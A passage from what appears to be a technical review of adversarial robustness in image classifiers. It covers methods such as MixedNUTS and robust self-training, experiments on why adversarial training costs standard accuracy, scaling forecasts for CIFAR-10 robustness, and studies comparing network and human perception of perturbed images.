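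The method fails if the robust network is right but not confident enough. If it gives 60% to "dog" and 20% to "horse", the averages are 36% and 52%, and the attack succeeds. MixedNUTS therefore sharpens the robust network's probabilities before averaging. If the 60% becomes 95%, "dog" wins with an average of 57%. A near-tie such as 40% against 35% stays close after moderate sharpening, so the ordinary network can still determine the answer. Sharpening works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

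| Dataset | Comparable robust network alone: standard / robust accuracy | MixedNUTS: standard / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of standard accuracy over the robust network it includes and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The combination is a classifier, so any limit that the data place on all classifiers applies to it. Most of the robust network's loss of standard accuracy was therefore unnecessary at its level of robustness.

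The first few points of standard accuracy can be recovered with little loss of robust accuracy, but further gains bring larger losses. An earlier method from Bai's group also mixes two networks, and its best CIFAR-100 version has a standard accuracy of 85.21% and a robust accuracy of 38.72%. Compared with MixedNUTS, it is 2.1 points more accurate on ordinary images and 3.1 points less accurate under attack.

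RobustBench lists MixedNUTS as using extra real data, which the robust networks in the CIFAR comparisons did not have, so some of the gain may come from that data. Its robust accuracies are also less certain than those of a single network, because its inventors measured them themselves with an adaptive version of AutoAttack, and the audits of earlier defences showed that such tests often miss a stronger attack.

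### Whether robust accuracy has reached a plateau

Between 2017 and 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.0% to 65.9%, or about seven points a year. It then rose more slowly, by less than two points a year on average, to 75.0% in 2025. Robust error still fell by about a quarter in those five years, so "plateau" is too strong a word. The word doesn't fit ImageNet at all, where the best robust accuracy rose from 38% in 2020 to 71% in 2024.

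The leaderboard understates progress. Bunzel notes that the newest model on it dates from 2024, and it includes neither Wu and colleagues' transformer nor the billion-parameter ImageNet model.

The computation needed for each additional point has risen steeply, however. Compared with Zekai Wang's team, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with a third more layers for five times as many passes, using nearly seven times the computation, and gained three points of robust accuracy. They put the total at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues gained 3.7 points by replacing their smaller transformer with a larger one and training it five times as long, which took about 16 times as much computing time, judging by the speeds they report.

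Some of the training computation was avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 robustness record with 20% less of it. With the same amount, they beat the record by about a point using a network one-third the size.

Researchers without such resources still get scores close to those of 2017. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, used a single consumer graphics card and a transformer already trained on ImageNet. After 40 passes of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network had a standard accuracy of 85.0% and an accuracy of 43.6% under 20 steps of PGD. Their own method updates only the 5% or so of weights to which the attack loss is most sensitive. For this network, it matches or slightly exceeds full adversarial training and uses less memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations.

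## Controlled experiments on what causes the accuracy cost

Leaderboard entries differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does little to explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Controlled experiments hold most factors fixed and vary the number of images, the features available to the network, the training procedure or the objective.

### Too little data

Tsipras et al. and Raghunathan et al. both trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 but found opposite trends. As the training set grew, the drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training increased in Tsipras et al. and decreased in Raghunathan et al.

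The two studies disagree about what happens with smaller training sets, but the range of sizes they tested can't explain this, because both went up to the full 50,000 images and found similar results there. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with half of the training images left unaltered, adversarial training on the full dataset lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points in Tsipras and colleagues' study and by 1.9 points in Raghunathan and colleagues' study.

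The choice of dataset explains part of the disagreement. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy most clearly on MNIST, where tolerance of small pixel changes helps with the task itself. Even on the full MNIST training set, it raised standard accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10.

The remaining differences are the budget and the training recipe. Tsipras and colleagues used a default ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and trained on attacked images only. Raghunathan and colleagues used 1/255 and 2/255, mixed in unaltered images, and trained until the network fitted nearly every training image, attacked or not. In Min and colleagues' theory, the accuracy lost by resisting a weak attacker first rises with more data and then falls. This could explain both results if a larger budget moves the peak to a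 larger training set, though that is a guess. Only the fall would be visible if the peak were below 1,250 images, the smallest subset that Raghunathan and colleagues used, and only the rise if it were near 50,000. Testing this would require repeating the experiment at several budgets up to 8/255, but Raghunathan and colleagues' network was too small to fit attacked images at that budget.

So the shrinking cost supports their theorem, in which the conflict comes from finite data, but only for attacks at most a quarter as large as the benchmark's.

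Experiments with extra unlabelled images give better evidence at the full budget. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) collected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small web pictures. They used robust self-training, in which an ordinary network's predictions serve as the labels. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the results with those of an ordinary network trained on the same extra images, a comparison missing from the leaderboard. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

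| Training method | Standard accuracy, labelled images only | Standard accuracy, with unlabelled images | Accuracy cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 7.9 → 4.6 points |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 11.2 → 6.7 points |

The gap in standard accuracy between the ordinary network and each robust method shrank by about 40%, even though the new images also raised the ordinary network's accuracy. Robust accuracy rose too, from 45.8% to 58.5% for adversarial training and from 55.4% to 63.1% for TRADES. Differences between training recipes may account for some of the gain, because the first column's figures for ordinary and adversarial training are identical to those Mądry and colleagues had published.

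The extra images help only if the second network is trained on them in the right way. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave a robust accuracy of 0.3%. A method that used the unlabelled images only to train for consistent answers, without the guessed labels, had a standard accuracy of 83.2%, lower than TRADES without any extra data. In another test, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from part of SVHN and found that robust self-training did nearly as well without them. Robust training therefore mostly lacks images rather than labels, which fits both the self-training theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues and the sample-size theorem of Schmidt and colleagues.

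Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how many training images robust classification needs, using networks whose robustness is provable. Every layer of these 1-Lipschitz networks is built so that its output can never change by more than its input does. As a result, if the correct label's score leads all others by more than √2 times the attack budget, no attack within that budget can succeed. They used an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep the computation constant.

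Each doubling of the training set added about five points of guaranteed robust accuracy. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. The gains from more data also tapered on MNIST, where accuracy was already high. The networks in these experiments reached about 62% on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The best comparable network reached 78.1%, but another group trained it with a million additional synthetic images. The difference works out to about 3.7 points per doubling of the data, though the second network was also more carefully designed.

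Prach and Lampert think robust accuracy may follow the logarithm of the number of training images because the distance from a test image to its nearest training image follows it too. From these distances they estimated that CIFAR-10 has about 28 effective dimensions. Covering the space densely enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to work well would then take about 10³¹ images. Neural networks generalise better than nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the estimate mainly rules out a brute-force solution.

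They also proved a theorem in the style of Nakkiran's second construction, with an arbitrary labelling rule and one tiny coordinate that reveals the label. With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep any learning algorithm's average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is trivial. As in the similar theorem of Li and colleagues, the arbitrary rule is the unrealistic part. The measured gain of several points per doubling is far larger than this theorem allows.

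### Features that an attacker can reverse

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues assumes that the data has features that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary image datasets contain many such features. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. They called a feature useful if that number correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation within the budget.

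Their first experiment tried to remove such features from CIFAR-10.

1. They took an adversarially trained network, on the assumption that the values in its last inner layer reflect mainly robust features.
2. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same inner values as the original.
3. They gave the result the original's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks.

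The network trained on the rebuilt images had a standard accuracy of about 85%, and about 48% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25. A network trained on the original images had a standard accuracy of about 95%, and less than 5% under the same attacks. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness and lowered standard accuracy by about ten points, as one would expect from Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. The loss is hard to interpret, though, because the rebuilt images contain only the features that one imperfect robust network had learned, so they may also lack some robust features.

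The second experiment did the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class at random for each training image, used PGD to alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted the wrong class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with one dog marked "cat" and the next marked "truck". A new network trained on it still correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the visible content of the training images had no relation to their labels, the network must have learned from the small changes.

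In a harsher version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled as horses, for example. A network that learned the visible content would be wrong on nearly every test image, but the new network got 43.7% right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that this network could also have learned from robust features, and that it picked up the non-robust ones even though the two disagreed.

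These results are strong evidence that useful non-robust features exist, and they explain why attacks transfer, since different networks learn the same features from the same data. Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features with methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. It found them much less useful there than ordinary or robust features, and concluded that they are shortcuts tied to one way of training. It also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little robustness under AutoAttack, which suggests that the first experiment's 48% was too high. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", use no predictive feature and exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

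Neither experiment shows whether a classifier needs non-robust features to be accurate, because a predictive pattern can be redundant if robust patterns carry the same information. Prach and Lampert's study addresses this question more directly. They object that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature is too broad to reveal much about a dataset, and use principal components instead. These are directions in image space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first few describe broad patterns of light and dark, and the last ones are too faint to see. Prach and Lampert deleted some components from every CIFAR-10 image and trained both kinds of network on what was left.

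| Components kept | Share of the variation | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, guaranteed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from the 2,560 components with the least variation, while a robust network does no better than chance. The ordinary network still reaches 39% from the 1,024 with the least, which hold 0.02% of the variation. These components are the kind of feature that Theorem 2.1 assumes, and finding them in real photographs did not require any network's adversarial examples.

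But the second row shows that the ordinary network lost only three points without the faint components. Prach and Lampert also trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture with two versions of the same loss function. One version gave a standard accuracy of 93.2% and no guaranteed robustness, and the other gave 76.8% and a guaranteed robust accuracy of 61.7%. Standard accuracy was about 16 points lower in the robust version, a drop about five times as large as the one from deleting the faint components. The first 512 components may contain other reversible patterns, so three points is not an upper limit on the contribution of such patterns. Still, the comparison suggests that the faint components, the most obvious candidates for Tsipras and colleagues' weak features, explain a small part of the loss in accuracy.

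### Network size and overfitting

The classic evidence that capacity matters comes from Mądry and colleagues, whose small networks learned to give every image the same label when trained against PGD. The effect also appears in less extreme comparisons. The fairly narrow network that Tsipras and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 lost 12.6 points of standard accuracy at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' larger one lost 7.9. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. With TRADES at its strongest setting, the smaller network's standard accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training, and the larger one's was 0.1 points higher. These results fit Nakkiran's theory, which predicts that the accuracy loss disappears when the network is large enough.

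On CIFAR-10, size can't be the whole explanation, because the networks are already large enough to fit the training images. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy on training and test images separately:

| Training method (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Ordinary images: training | Ordinary images: test | Attacked images: training | Attacked images: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
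| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network is accurate and robust on the images it trained on. Its 10.3-point drop in standard accuracy appears almost entirely on new images. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set with guaranteed robustness, but it also did badly on test images.

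The theorems about scarce data predict this pattern, which also matches Li and colleagues' result that resisting attacks on the training set can be far easier than resisting them on new inputs. But the pattern doesn't refute Theorem 2.1, because a large enough network could also memorise a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, resist attacks on it, and still fail on new points.

If the problem is poor generalisation, standard remedies for overfitting should narrow the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary training. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of TRADES at a middle setting from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout also helped the ordinary network a little, so the gap narrowed by less than TRADES improved, from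 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller. The gap for adversarial training fell from 10.3 to 8.7 points, with no gain in robust accuracy, and the gap for TRADES at its strongest setting barely changed. Robust accuracy was measured with only ten steps of PGD, so a stronger attack would lower all the robust figures.

A second remedy is to stop training sooner. In ordinary deep learning, a network can usually keep training long after it has fitted its training images without doing worse on new ones. Rice and colleagues found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that during adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images eventually rises while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, often soon after a cut in the learning rate. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255, using weights from earlier in training reduced the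 robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training was as robust as the more elaborate methods of the time, so some of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 may have come from stopping at a better moment. Early stopping improves robust accuracy but does not by itself fix the loss of standard accuracy.

### Separate statistics for attacked images

Training on adversarial examples raised accuracy on a large dataset in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019). Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that the usual loss of accuracy came from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from ordinary ones, so a layer given both rescales them using a mixture that suits neither.

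AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), the method uses this second set both to generate attacked images and to train on them, while ordinary images use only the first set. Both kinds of image share all other weights, and the second set is discarded at test time.

AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B8, a large convolutional network, from 84.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet. This was a record for training without outside data, and it beat a network with nine times as many parameters that had also trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. For the slightly smaller EfficientNet-B7, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists gains of 0.7% on ImageNet, 6.5% on a version damaged by noise, blur and the like, and 7.0% on a collection of unusually hard photographs.

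So learning from adversarial examples does not have to damage the features a network uses on ordinary images. This weakens explanations in which the attacked images themselves cause the accuracy loss, including a simple reading of Raghunathan and colleagues' linear example, where correctly labelled altered copies distort the other weights. It has much less bearing on the trade-off theorems, which concern a single classifier that must be both accurate and robust, whereas AdvProp's final network processes ordinary images using some layers trained only on such images. Raghunathan and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues used small perturbations and evaluated only standard accuracy, so it is unclear whether the network gained any robustness.

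### What the objective demands

Changing the threat model can eliminate the loss of standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. For each training image, they tried ten random combinations and trained on the worst. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. With robust self-training, the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%. A tilted photograph of a ship is a plausible new photograph of a ship, so this training probably acts like extra data. The loss at 8/255 therefore depends on which changes the network is trained to withstand and is not a general result of worst-case training.

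Pang and colleagues, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), attribute the accuracy cost to the requirement that a classifier's output not change at all when an attacker slightly alters the input. The usual objective compares the network's output on an altered image with the label of the original. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each input is a shade of grey, and that the probability of the label "light" rises steadily from 0 at a shade of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. The probability is then 70% at 0.52 and 40% at 0.49. If the attacker moves an input from 0.52 to 0.49, a network that outputs the true probability of 40% is penalised for not outputting 70%. The objective therefore favours a flatter function than the true one, which Pang and colleagues call an overcorrection towards smoothness.

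Their alternative, SCORE, compares the network's output on an altered input with the true probabilities for that input. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere then has no error of either kind, so the conflict disappears. Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so the practical method uses a bound instead. In training, it replaces the KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with a squared error. Pang and colleagues report that this eases the trade-off in experiments.

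SCORE is a probabilistic analogue of the exact-in-the-ball definition, and it is too permissive in the same way as the "adaptive" robust loss. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, it would not penalise the Bayes classifier for the attacks that reverse nearly all its predictions.

The new definition can matter for only a minority of CIFAR-10 images, since few are ambiguous and a change of 8/255 seldom alters what an image shows. Pang and colleagues still expect some trade-off when training data are limited, and cite Schmidt and colleagues' theorem as the reason.

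*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that also relaxes the demand for sameness, but does so inside the network. The team first experimented on CIFAR-10 images near the decision boundary, meaning those that a network labels correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can flip. They trained one network with the full budget for every correctly labelled image, and others in which these boundary images received only the reduced attack or none. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the reduced attack gave better standard accuracy. When they instead weakened the attack on all the other images, robustness collapsed.

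Full-strength attacks on the boundary images were therefore costing accuracy and buying nothing. Wang, Ye and colleagues' explanation is that these images force the network to draw a needlessly complicated boundary. They want its inner values to shift in proportion to a change in the image, as long as the label stays the same. Their training method has two parts:

- Boundary images receive a fixed, reduced attack.
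- The program makes two varied copies of each image, for instance by cropping, attacks both, and blends the results. An extra term in the loss asks that the network's output on the blend match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

The table gives standard accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the model to give consistent outputs on two attacked copies but doesn't blend them.

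| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.4% / 47.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 86.9% / 50.8% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 60.8% / 27.7% | 59.9% / 27.8% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, Robust Alignment improved both standard and robust accuracy for the smaller network, and mainly robust accuracy for the larger one. Cons-AT had already achieved most of the smaller network's gain, and several of the remaining differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Adding Robust Alignment to one of the strongest existing methods for small networks raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

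Standard and robust accuracy both rose, so ordinary adversarial training had not reached the limit for these networks, whatever that limit is. The gains were small, though, with standard accuracy rising by no more than two points. By comparison, the 500,000 unlabelled images had raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by almost 13.

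## Scaling forecasts and tests on human observers

More images and larger networks have raised both standard and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would stop. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. They used more than 200 training runs to derive formulas that predict a network's loss before anyone trains it.

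### The fitted formula

The team measured image quality by FID, a standard score for how far the statistics of synthetic images are from those of real ones. A score of 0 means no measurable difference, and the seven generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, their main formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

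L is the TRADES loss on test images that 40 steps of PGD have altered.

- The term with N is the loss due to limited network size. Doubling N cuts it by about 15%.
- The term with D is the loss due to limited data, and doubling D also cuts it by about 15%. Poorer images make this term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.
- The last term is the loss that remains however large N and D become. It is 0.48 for perfect synthetic images and 0.56 for those from the best generator.

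A straight line converts this loss into robust accuracy, which is 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. For the team's best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, and the predicted accuracy is 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, although it saw five times as many images as any network used to fit the formula. Other settings give these predictions:

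| Network and training data | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run on the best generator used in the fit | 0.73 | 71% |
| Best network | 0.70 | 74% |
| Unlimited size and data, best generator | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10²⁵ operations, perfect synthetic images | 0.53 | 86% |
| 10³⁰ operations, perfect synthetic images | 0.49 | 89% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect synthetic images | 0.48 | 90% |

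The predicted ceiling of 90% assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images. With images from the best generator, the ceiling is 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network. According to the formula, that much computation would be best used to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. Network size and dataset size should grow at nearly the same rate, which agrees with the law of robustness.

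### Extrapolating from 71% to 90%

None of the networks used in the fit came close to a loss of 0.48. That figure is extrapolated from how the loss levels off at much higher values, and a small change in the curve shifts it. A second formula, which the team fitted to more of the runs, gives 0.52 and lowers the ceiling to 87%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. The line matches the trained networks closely, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. Nobody knows whether it bends before the loss falls to 0.48.

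The constants also describe one type of network trained in one way. According to the formula, even an infinitely large WideResNet that sees 50 million images once, all from the best generator, would reach only about 74%. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images and reached 74.97%. Longer training on the same images may explain some of the difference, but a better design could also change the constants.

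Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had made a cruder forecast from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and found that accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which adds 1.4 points to a network at 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points for the next tenfold increase after their best network. The difference is unsurprising, since Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images and found that robustness grew faster with computation when they included such images.

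Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this power law cannot hold indefinitely. Its forecasts for distant targets are also very imprecise. The published exponent of 0.01 is rounded and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so going from 60% to 90% could take between 10¹² and 10³⁵ times the computation. If the exponent is exactly 0.01, the factor is about 10¹⁸. Training details also matter a great deal. When Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a published network that had scored 63.58%, they got 59.92%. By their own power law, making up that difference would take several hundred times the computation.

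Nobody seems to have tested the 90% ceiling directly since then. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 points, but it averaged over random changes, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than AutoAttack. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues, who include two of the forecasters, still describe CIFAR-10 as unsolved. They found that using more computation per answer made models that answer questions about images more robust mainly when the models already had some robustness from adversarial training.

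### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some altered images no longer match their original label. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions and then the originals, and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the altered versions.

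The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle, while the rest showed no clear object.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
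|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid test images account for 28% of the network's robust errors. Without them, the network still trails the estimate for people by 17 points, so they explain only part of its failure.

The estimate for people assumes that they would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked. They labelled about 64% of the altered versions of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. That was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the "invalid" images were probably hard to recognise before the attack.

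The study had only three observers, all of whom worked on the project and knew that the images had been attacked. The web page they used also displayed each person's score and rate of agreement with the network. These conditions could have made the observers more suspicious of the images or more careful, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

A more serious problem is that the attack targeted the network, not the observers. The same arithmetic gives GPT-4 a score of 85.31%, well above the most robust CIFAR-10 network, only because GPT-4 was not the target. The team acknowledges that these figures do not estimate how well any observer would do against an attack designed for that observer. The 90.46% figure is at best an upper limit on human robust accuracy, and its closeness to the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. An image that people cannot recognise may also keep traces of its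 original class that a better network could use.

Two other papers question the assumption that changes of 8/255 go unnoticed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows attacks within this budget that appear to turn a house into a road and a sea into a mountain. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers detected changes of this size more than 80% of the time. However, people can notice a change and still recognise the class, and most altered images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues remained recognisable.

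### Changes that sway people

No one can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so experimenters attack networks and show people the resulting images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed image changes that fooled ten networks at once. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, and they changed each pixel by at most 32 of the 255 intensity steps. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

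People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the experimenters flipped the same change upside down before adding it, so general damage to the image cannot explain the effect. In another test, neither available answer was correct. People might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that slower processing in the brain may provide real robustness, or may only stop attacks on these networks from transferring to people.

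Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They altered photographs, each consisting of 150,528 colour values, by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. After viewing the images for 200 milliseconds, 119 people sorted them into nine classes. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, whereas guessing would give 11%. Changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Results differed little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing is not the main explanation.

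The budget was large, though. A change of length 30 moves each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps on average, whereas ImageNet benchmarks allow 4, and it is ten times the ℓ2 budget used to train the network. Still, it is less than a quarter of the typical distance of 130 between two photographs. People needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be disrupted equally. That may overstate human robustness, because Gaziv and colleagues could only find weaknesses that people share with their networks. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, which likewise reported that subtle changes influence both people and machines.

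### When a network ignores a real change

A network can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied excessive invariance, where a small change alters an image's true class but not the network's prediction. In one example, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, though random noise of the same length is barely visible. A network robust to every change of length 19 would correctly ignore the noise but would also classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A network robust only to smaller changes avoids this mistake but may misclassify images after changes that don't matter to people. No limit on ℓ2 length solves both problems, because ℓ2 length is a poor measure of how different two pictures look.

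They tested this on MNIST. A program took each of 100 digits, found the most similar digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
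|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the networks they tested is proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but it applies to the original labels. A network that answered exactly as these people did would fail the benchmark on 88% of the hand-edited digits.

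Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. On the successful edits at 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are the reverse of non-robust ones. These features predict the label in the dataset and are very hard to change, but they do not determine what the image shows. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attacker to alter.

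These results also limit what the separation test of Yang and colleagues can show. MNIST passes the test at a budget of 0.3, even though people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the program's edits at that budget, because the edited digits are not in the dataset. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably less affected, since Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes that reliably fooled people were about three times as large.

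When perturbations exceed the budget, a network's label can stay the same long after people would stop recognising the object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) turned recognisable objects into coloured noise while the network's label and near-total confidence stayed the same. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident of a given class. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even the best network's figure was far above that for photographs. The comparison with photographs exaggerates the difference between networks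 and people, because people also recognise a cat under faint noise, and such images vary in every dimension.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust ImageNet networks with people more directly. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice could match only one network of a pair, but a network that classified the pictures as people do would have scored above 85%.

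Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy did not predict which networks agreed most with people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, and these pictures were not restricted to that region.

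### The argument from human vision

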